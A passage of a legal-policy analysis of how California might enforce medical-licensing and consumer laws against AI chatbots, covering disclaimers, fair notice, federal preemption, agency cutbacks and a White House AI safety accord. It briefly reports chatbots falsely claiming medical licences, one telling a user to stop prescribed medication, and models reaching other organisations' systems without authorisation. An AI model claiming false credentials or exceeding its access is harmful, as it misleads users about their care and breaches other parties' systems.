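A notice can correct a false impression, but only if people are likely to see it and believe it over the product's other claims. In *Williams v. Gerber Products* (2008), the Ninth Circuit applied California consumer law to a children's snack with pictures of fruit on the front of the package. It held that shoppers should not have to read the ingredients on the side to discover that the pictures were misleading. By the same reasoning, a faint disclaimer below a chat window would not correct a character's statement that it holds a medical licence.

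A user who asks a character whether it is really licensed may be checking whether the fiction is true. The company has a strong defence if the character replies that it is an AI playing a doctor and has no licence, but a weaker one if the character invents a licence number, because the company has then used the fiction to answer a question about the real world. The National Law Review article makes a similar point, that disclaimers may not be enough if a product lets characters claim credentials and offer assessments.

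Disclaimers are a weaker defence against a charge of unlicensed practice, because someone who says "I'm not a doctor, but you have pneumonia" has still made a diagnosis.

In 2002, California's legislature created an unusual exception for alternative healers. Under sections 2053.5 and 2053.6 of the Business and Professions Code, people without a medical licence can offer some health services if they first disclose in writing that they are not licensed physicians, explain the treatment and their training, and get the client's written acknowledgement. They must also say that the treatment is alternative or complementary to services the state licenses. They lose the protection if they prescribe drugs, tell a client to stop taking a prescribed drug, imply that they are physicians, or wilfully diagnose and treat someone in a way that risks serious harm.

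A chatbot company could try to use this exception by adding a disclosure and an acknowledgement to its sign-up process. That would not help in the case of the man in Stockton whose chatbot told him to stop taking his blood pressure tablets, though it might help if a chatbot only told the woman in Fresno that she had depression. Even then, mainstream psychiatry is not obviously "alternative", and it would be hard to describe a program's training in the way the law intends. The exception still gives a careful company a reason to do more than print "not medical advice" at the bottom of the screen.

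### Fair notice

The Constitution also requires a law to give people a reasonable idea of what it forbids. California has already lost on this point over AB 2098, a 2022 law that let the medical boards discipline doctors for giving patients COVID "misinformation". The law defined this as false information "contradicted by contemporary scientific consensus contrary to the standard of care" (*Hoeg v. Newsom*, 2023). Judge Shubb, who later decided *Kory*, blocked the law for the doctors who had sued. He found that the definition did not give fair notice, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Blocks Doctor COVID Misinformation Ban As Unconstitutionally Vague* (2023).

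Judges can disagree about such questions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Blocks California Ban on COVID "Treatment or Advice"* notes that *McDonald v. Lawson* had been decided differently four weeks earlier. The legislature then repealed AB 2098, and the Ninth Circuit dismissed appeals over it without settling the matter.

"Diagnose" is a much clearer word than "consensus", because the statute defines it and courts have applied similar laws for more than a century. A new way of breaking an old law does not make the law unfair. The company has a better argument about borderline answers, such as telling a user that her symptoms are "consistent with depression". It could also quote the BCSA, which said in August only that some uses of technology "may" violate the licensing laws. If the regulator was still working out whether they did, a company could reasonably claim not to have known.

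The state could cite in reply Bonta's advisories of January 2025 and the Medical Board's position that AI may not practise medicine. It could also send the company a letter before suing. This defence does more to reduce penalties than to prevent an injunction, because an injunction governs future conduct and specifies what the company must stop doing.

A California agency can enforce a statute against a new product without first writing a regulation. But it may not enforce a general policy of its own that should have gone through the public rulemaking process. California lawyers call such a policy an "underground regulation". The Board of Psychology's advisory might be one, at least where it treats any misleading "clinical terminology" as forbidden.

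Winning that argument might not help the company much. In *Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw* (1996), the California Supreme Court rejected a labour agency's written policy on these grounds, but then interpreted the underlying wage rules itself and held that they could still protect the workers. A board would do best to rely on the words of the statute rather than its advisory.

### Which claims would survive

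The table ranks the likely claims from strongest to weakest. The ranking accounts only for these five defences, not for any argument that federal law overrides state law.

| Rank | Claim | Most useful defence | Prospects for the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lending or holding customers' money without a licence | None of the five is strong | Very good |
| 2 | A company's own chatbot falsely claims a medical licence | Fiction, if the user asked for it | Very good |
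| 3 | A company makes misleading claims about its AI product | A clear notice | Good, if the evidence is |
| 4 | A character designed by a user falsely claims a licence | Section 230 for the description, fiction for the conversation | Good if the model invents the licence |
| 5 | Personal investment advice for a fee, without registration | Free speech | Fairly good |
| 6 | Diagnosis by a chatbot marketed for health | Free speech, because the company cannot get a licence | Uncertain |
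| 7 | Diagnosis by a general-purpose chatbot that says it is not a doctor | Free speech and the meaning of "person" | Doubtful |
| 8 | General health information | Free speech and the wording of the statute | Very poor |

The sixth and seventh claims differ in how the product is marketed. A company that advertises a symptom checker has chosen to offer diagnoses, so it can hardly deny that they are its own act or that it expected medical laws to apply. The developer of a general-purpose AI can plausibly argue both points, and a court would worry more about how much ordinary conversation an order might suppress.

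The ranking is inconvenient for Chopra if he wants to sue the largest developers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to hold medical licences in the Spotlight PA test, and OpenAI's finance tools cannot move money. His departments would probably have to rely on the claims in the lower half of the table unless they find that a leading company has deceived its customers.

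## Federal regulators, self-regulation and federal limits on state law

Chopra argues that states must act because federal regulators will not enforce the law against AI companies and the companies cannot be left to police themselves. He is largely right about federal regulators in consumer finance, but less so elsewhere. In medicine, federal enforcement hardly matters because no federal agency licenses doctors. If a chatbot tells a woman in Fresno that she has depression, California decides whether that is unlicensed practice.

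### Cutbacks at the CFPB and the FTC

Rohit Chopra's best evidence is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which he led until Trump fired him in February 2025. The bureau's new leaders then told staff to stop most of their work, and in April they tried to dismiss nearly 1,500 of about 1,700 employees. A federal judge blocked the dismissals, and the case was still in court in early 2026. In July 2025 Congress also cut the maximum the bureau can draw each year from the Federal Reserve, which funds it. The 2025 limit fell from about $823 million to about $446 million.

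The bureau also dropped cases. In January 2025, while Chopra still ran the bureau, it sued Capital One for allegedly cheating savers out of more than $2 billion in interest. His successors dropped the suit six weeks later, and in May New York's attorney general sued the bank over the same accounts. Chopra wants states to step in this way. California's DFPI is well placed to do so because the federal Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets state regulators enforce the ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices against companies that operate under state law.

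The FTC has shrunk less. It had about 1,300 employees at the start of 2025, and its chairman told Congress that May that he planned to cut that to about 1,100. He asked for $383.6 million for the following year, roughly 10% less than before. In December 2025 the commission also cancelled its order restricting Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, and cited the Trump administration's AI policy.

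Gibson Dunn observes that Chopra, Newsom and Bonta all present California as filling the gap that these cutbacks left. But Chopra wanted states to do more well before the cutbacks. In 2019, when he was at the FTC, he opposed federal preemption of state data protection laws. (Preemption is the rule that a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law.) In his last days at the CFPB, he published a report encouraging states to strengthen their consumer laws. He would probably be making the same argument without the cutbacks, though they have made it more urgent.

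### Federal investigations of AI companies

In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. The investigation had begun that summer. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

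A subpoena is a legal demand that the FTC can ask a court to enforce. The BCSA is not publicly known to have issued one to any AI company. So four weeks before Chopra said in New York that he doubted federal regulators would enforce the law, the FTC had confirmed an investigation more advanced than his own. The FTC may close that investigation without bringing a case, but Chopra's technology inquiry could also end that way.

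The FTC's investigation also concerns different questions. The commission can act if a company deceives people about its safeguards or its use of data, but it cannot decide who may practise medicine in California. A successful federal case could therefore leave the licensing question unresolved, as the DoNotPay case did.

### The Federal Reserve studies AI

Chopra expressed doubts about the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, even though it had published a Financial Stability Report on Friday 13 November in which 87% of the contacts it surveyed cited AI as a salient risk to the financial system, according to CNA. They worried about cyberattacks, complicated financing of AI projects and the chance that disappointing AI profits would drag down share prices. However, the Fed usually surveys only about two dozen people for these reports, and their fears are weak evidence of what the Fed will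 do.

On Monday, the day Chopra spoke, Fed governor Michael Barr gave a speech in Milan about AI and financial stability, his fourth speech solely about AI in a year (Barr 2026, *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*). He warned that trading models might all follow each other, and that self-learning algorithms might manipulate markets. He also thought that AI agents acting for bank customers could speed up a bank run, since they can move deposits much faster than people can. A bank might not be able to tell whether the customer had authorised the agent.

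So at least one senior Fed official was assessing the weaknesses that Chopra had in mind. But Barr gave up his post as the Fed's head of bank supervision in February 2025, and a speech by one governor does not bind any bank. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that federal banking agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. This supports a narrower version of Chopra's complaint, that federal officials have described the danger in some detail but have not yet told banks what to do about it.

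Even an active Fed would not replace California's regulators. It supervises banks and their parent companies, mainly for financial soundness. A start-up whose AI assistant steers borrowers to the lender that pays it most does not threaten financial stability, so the Fed has no obvious reason to notice it, but the DFPI does.

### The White House accord

President Trump takes the opposite view from Chopra on self-regulation. On 29 September 2026, he and leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

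The companies agreed to four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will then make an independent assessment, and a committee of the company's board will receive the results and make sure the company fixes any problems. On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines. The table follows the wording in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), and the last column shows what someone outside the company could realistically verify.

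| Commitment | Deadline | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | The auditor's name, if the company publishes it |
| Announce a process for internal controls, including on models that enter systems in unexpected ways | 31 December 2026 | The announcement |
| Have minimum standards for internal controls in place | 31 January 2027 | Little, unless the company publishes them |
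| "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Whether the committee met, but probably not what it found |

Most of these checks show whether a company has set up a process, not whether its models are safe. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or require a single testing method. The companies will meet among themselves to develop standards. A company could hire a lenient auditor, give it a narrow task and still meet the December deadline.

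The accord has no penalty for a company that misses a deadline. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding". The White House could embarrass the company, or Congress could turn the commitments into law, a step the signatories accepted might eventually make sense.

AI companies' voluntary promises could also give states more to enforce. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A company that falsely tells customers it has independently audited controls may be deceiving them under the FTC Act or California's UCL. Bonta has already sued OpenAI, calling its promises about safety and security deceptive, according to the Associated Press. However,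 a prosecutor would find it much harder to build a case on a missed "aim" than on a false statement of fact.

The signatories have publicly disclosed some of their failures. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents, though Hugging Face, the victim in OpenAI's case, had already reported the attack.

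The accord covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into other systems, none of which has much to do with licences. A company could comply fully while its chatbot diagnosed patients or its finance assistant took secret referral payments. Spotlight PA's test is better evidence on self-regulation in Chopra's field. It suggests that some companies stop their chatbots from claiming medical licences and others do not. It is hard to know how much the careful companies would do this without a law against false titles.

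### The executive order on state AI laws

The federal government may try to stop California from regulating AI even if it does little to regulate AI itself. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered burdensome. The order tells federal agencies to look for ways to challenge or discourage such laws. It does not itself preempt any state law, as Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) explains.

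The Justice Department set up a task force on 9 January 2026 to sue states over their AI laws. The order required the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and attach conditions to part of a federal broadband programme's funding, an estimated $21 billion nationally. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the FTC to explain when its statute overrides state AI laws.

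The task force had filed no lawsuits by March, and in mid-June the Associated Press found no indication that the White House had sued over a state's AI law or withheld money (*Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, ABC News, 2026). States introduced more AI bills this year than last, and Republicans introduced some of them. No federal lawsuit against a California licensing law appears to be public.

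Colorado is a partial exception. Its AI law, which required companies to guard against discrimination, was the only one the order named. Colorado has since replaced it with lighter disclosure rules that start in 2027. Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026) attributes the change to industry pressure and legal challenges, so the order may have contributed without the federal government having to win in court.

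The task force would have difficulty challenging California's licensing laws. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) compares the task force's job with two successful examples of preemption, airline prices and car emissions. In both, Congress passed a statute barring states from regulating. No such statute exists for AI, and a president cannot create one by ordering lawyers to sue.

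The task force also plans to argue that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, according to a memo described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though farmers in other states raise nearly all of those pigs. California's medical licensing law applies equally to developers inside and outside the state, and only to what their products tell people in California.

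The White House has also said it won't target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. That exception easily covers a case over a chatbot that falsely claims to be a doctor. It applies less clearly to a case against a truthful chatbot for discussing depression, although the state would call that consumer protection too.

### The FTC's theory of accuracy

The FTC published its response to the order, a proposed policy statement, on 1 July 2026, more than three months late. The agency reasons that users expect a chatbot to try to answer accurately, so a developer that secretly steers the answers toward another goal deceives them. Mondaq's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement On AI Accuracy And Preemption Of State AI Laws* (2026) interprets the proposal as suggesting that federal law may preempt a state law that requires such steering.

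Lawyers disagree about how strongly the FTC's proposed policy statement supports preempting state law. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) argues that the statement makes no meaningful case for preemption and lays out a fairly aggressive theory for regulating AI developers. *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (National Law Review, 2026) also finds no formal preemption rule in it. Both seem right, since a policy statement is only an agency's view of the law, and this one is still a proposal.

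The theory poses no threat to AB 489, since the FTC has no wish to protect chatbots that claim false medical titles.

Section 2052, the ban on unlicensed practice, could cause more conflict between state and federal regulators. A developer might make its chatbot vague about symptoms because it fears a lawsuit from the Medical Board of California. But the FTC counts attempts to limit legal exposure, and avoidance of controversial topics, among the goals that can secretly distort an answer. The board could therefore criticise a clear diagnosis and the FTC a vague one. The developer could avoid this by having the chatbot say openly that it won't diagnose users in California, since that would not deceive them. The notice would have to be prominent, because the FTC doubts that small print is enough.

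### Bills in Congress

Congress could block California far more effectively than the president can, but it has repeatedly declined. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. An attempt to add a moratorium to a defence bill also failed. The administration then published a policy framework urging Congress to override state laws inconsistent with its approach. In June 2026 a bipartisan draft bill in the House drew heavy criticism from senior members of both parties.

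The latest proposals leave states more room to regulate. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major ones put forward by 4 December: a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a federal regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none would override stronger state laws. None has passed, and members will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't become law when a new Congress meets in January.

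These proposals deal with the most advanced models, not with who may give medical or financial advice. Chopra's departments could probably bring the same cases even if one of the proposals passed. A return of the moratorium would be a greater danger to California, and the damage would depend on its wording.

### National banks and *Cantero*

Congress has written preemption rules for banking but not for AI. A state cannot require national banks to get its permission to take deposits or lend money. It is less clear whether they must obey other state consumer laws, a question the Supreme Court took up in *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024).

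Alex Cantero had a mortgage from Bank of America, which held money in escrow for his property taxes and insurance. New York law requires lenders to pay at least 2% interest on such accounts. The bank paid none and argued that federal law exempted it. A federal appeals court agreed, reasoning broadly that a state may not control how a national bank uses its powers.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning and sent the case back. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, federal law preempts a state consumer finance law if it discriminates against national banks or prevents or significantly interferes with the exercise of their powers. The Court told judges to assess the nature and degree of the interference in practice by comparing the law with those in its earlier cases. It did not draw a clear line, so banks and states cannot be sure in advance whether a law is preempted.

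*Franklin National Bank v. New York* (1954), one of those earlier cases, resembles a dispute over titles. New York had forbidden most banks to use the word "savings" in advertisements, and the Court held that the state could not apply the ban to a national bank. If California tried to stop a national bank from calling its chatbot a "savings adviser", the bank would cite *Franklin*. The bank would have a much weaker defense if its chatbot deceived customers about a loan's interest rate, because deceiving customers is not a banking power and general fraud laws hardly interfere with honest banks.

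In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a state attorney general may sue a national bank to enforce valid state law, but may not demand its records outside a lawsuit the way a bank supervisor does. Bonta is therefore a more plausible plaintiff against Chase or Bank of America than the DFPI.

An AI company that supplies a national bank is unlikely to get the same protection. Dodd-Frank provides that federal banking law does not displace state law for a bank's subsidiaries, affiliates or agents. If the supplier denied being the bank's agent, it would be an independent software seller with an even weaker claim to the bank's privileges. Its best argument would be that regulating the software in practice regulates the bank. Under *Cantero*, a judge would have to examine how much that regulation actually affected the bank.

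### Why licensing laws are harder to preempt

Nearly all the federal proposals target laws about AI. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asked Congress to temporarily override certain state laws "specific to artificial intelligence". Section 2052 is not specific to AI. The House-passed version of the 2025 moratorium also largely spared general laws that treated AI the same as comparable systems.

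If Congress forbade states to enforce "any law regulating AI systems", AB 489 would be at serious risk of being preempted, as would AB 1979 and SB 503, the two California laws on clinical AI that take effect in January. Section 2054, the older ban on falsely using medical titles, would probably survive, so the state could still make a similar case without AB 489, its clearest statute.

Section 2052 would be more open to dispute. A developer would argue that California is regulating an AI system whenever it applies the section to a chatbot, and California would answer that the same rule applies to everyone. The "no AI exception" position helps California here, because a regulator that treats software exactly as it treats people can say that it has no AI policy for Congress to preempt. That argument weakens if the boards start writing special rules for chatbots, as the Board of Psychology has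 come close to doing in its advisory.

Courts are also reluctant to assume that Congress meant to take over the regulation of medicine. In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the US attorney general tried to use federal drug law to stop Oregon doctors from prescribing lethal drugs to terminally ill patients, which state law allowed. The Supreme Court ruled against him, partly because states have traditionally regulated medical practice and Congress had not clearly said otherwise. Even the federal rules on medical devices, which override many state requirements, make an exception for state licensing of doctors, nurses and other health professionals. Federal clearance of a company's diagnostic software would therefore not necessarily exempt the company from section 2052.

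Congress can overcome this presumption by writing clearly, however, and it has already stopped states from licensing investment advisers who register with the SEC. A statute that allowed federally approved AI systems to give medical advice in every state would defeat most of Chopra's theory, but Congress does not appear close to passing one.

### One national rule or fifty

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have all called for national standards instead of differing laws in 50 states, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Their argument has some force for licensing, because a developer offers more or less the same chatbot everywhere while the states' rules on AI therapy differ. The developer must either work out where each user is or follow the strictest state's rules for everyone. In the second case, lawmakers in a strict state such as Illinois would in effect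 decide what a chatbot may tell someone in Texas.

A start-up that cannot pay lawyers to track these rules, as a large company can, may avoid health care. Supporters of preemption also worry about competition with China, which Trump has given as a reason to restrain the states. That concern seems weak here, because a ban on chatbots posing as psychiatrists would be unlikely to slow research on advanced models, although a developer could lose some useful business if section 2052 is read broadly.

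Differences between state laws pose little problem for false titles, because a chatbot that never claims a licence complies with every state's rules on them. Doctors, lawyers and mortgage lenders have also worked under differing state rules for generations. Where the differences became too burdensome, states often agreed to recognise each other's licences. Chopra's wish for states to act together might lead to something similar for AI, but it would be slow and would need agreement between states that currently disagree about whether AI therapy should exist.

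In September the attorneys general of 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa, including Bonta, sent Congress a joint letter asking for federal oversight of safety testing, government-led responses to incidents, and international cooperation on the pace of AI development. They also demanded that Congress leave state laws in place and give state officials full authority to enforce the new federal protections, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). They therefore want national rules to be a minimum that states can add to, while the industry wants a single standard that replaces state rules.

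The letter complicates Chopra's argument a little. Its signatories wrote that they were already using state laws against AI developers, but that "federal oversight is urgently needed to prevent future disasters", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI*, a repost of an ABC News report. They evidently don't think states can replace the federal government. A licensing board can stop a chatbot from calling itself a doctor, but it can't test whether an unreleased model might hack into another company.

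A compromise is possible. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*, Colorado's attorney general, who also signed the joint letter, accepts that Congress could preempt state regulation if the federal law were strong and state attorneys general could enforce it. Such a law would preserve Bonta's role but might leave the licensing boards with less to do.

On 22 November the National Governors Association proposed a division of authority that suits Chopra better. Washington would handle AI risks of national and international scope, and states would govern the use of AI in areas they already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Governors of both parties supported this, and professional licensing is one of the clearest examples of such an area. Developers would still object that a chatbot with users in every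 state is a national product. But a bank's website or a doctor's video call can also reach every state, and Congress has overridden much state law for national banks while leaving medical licences to the states.
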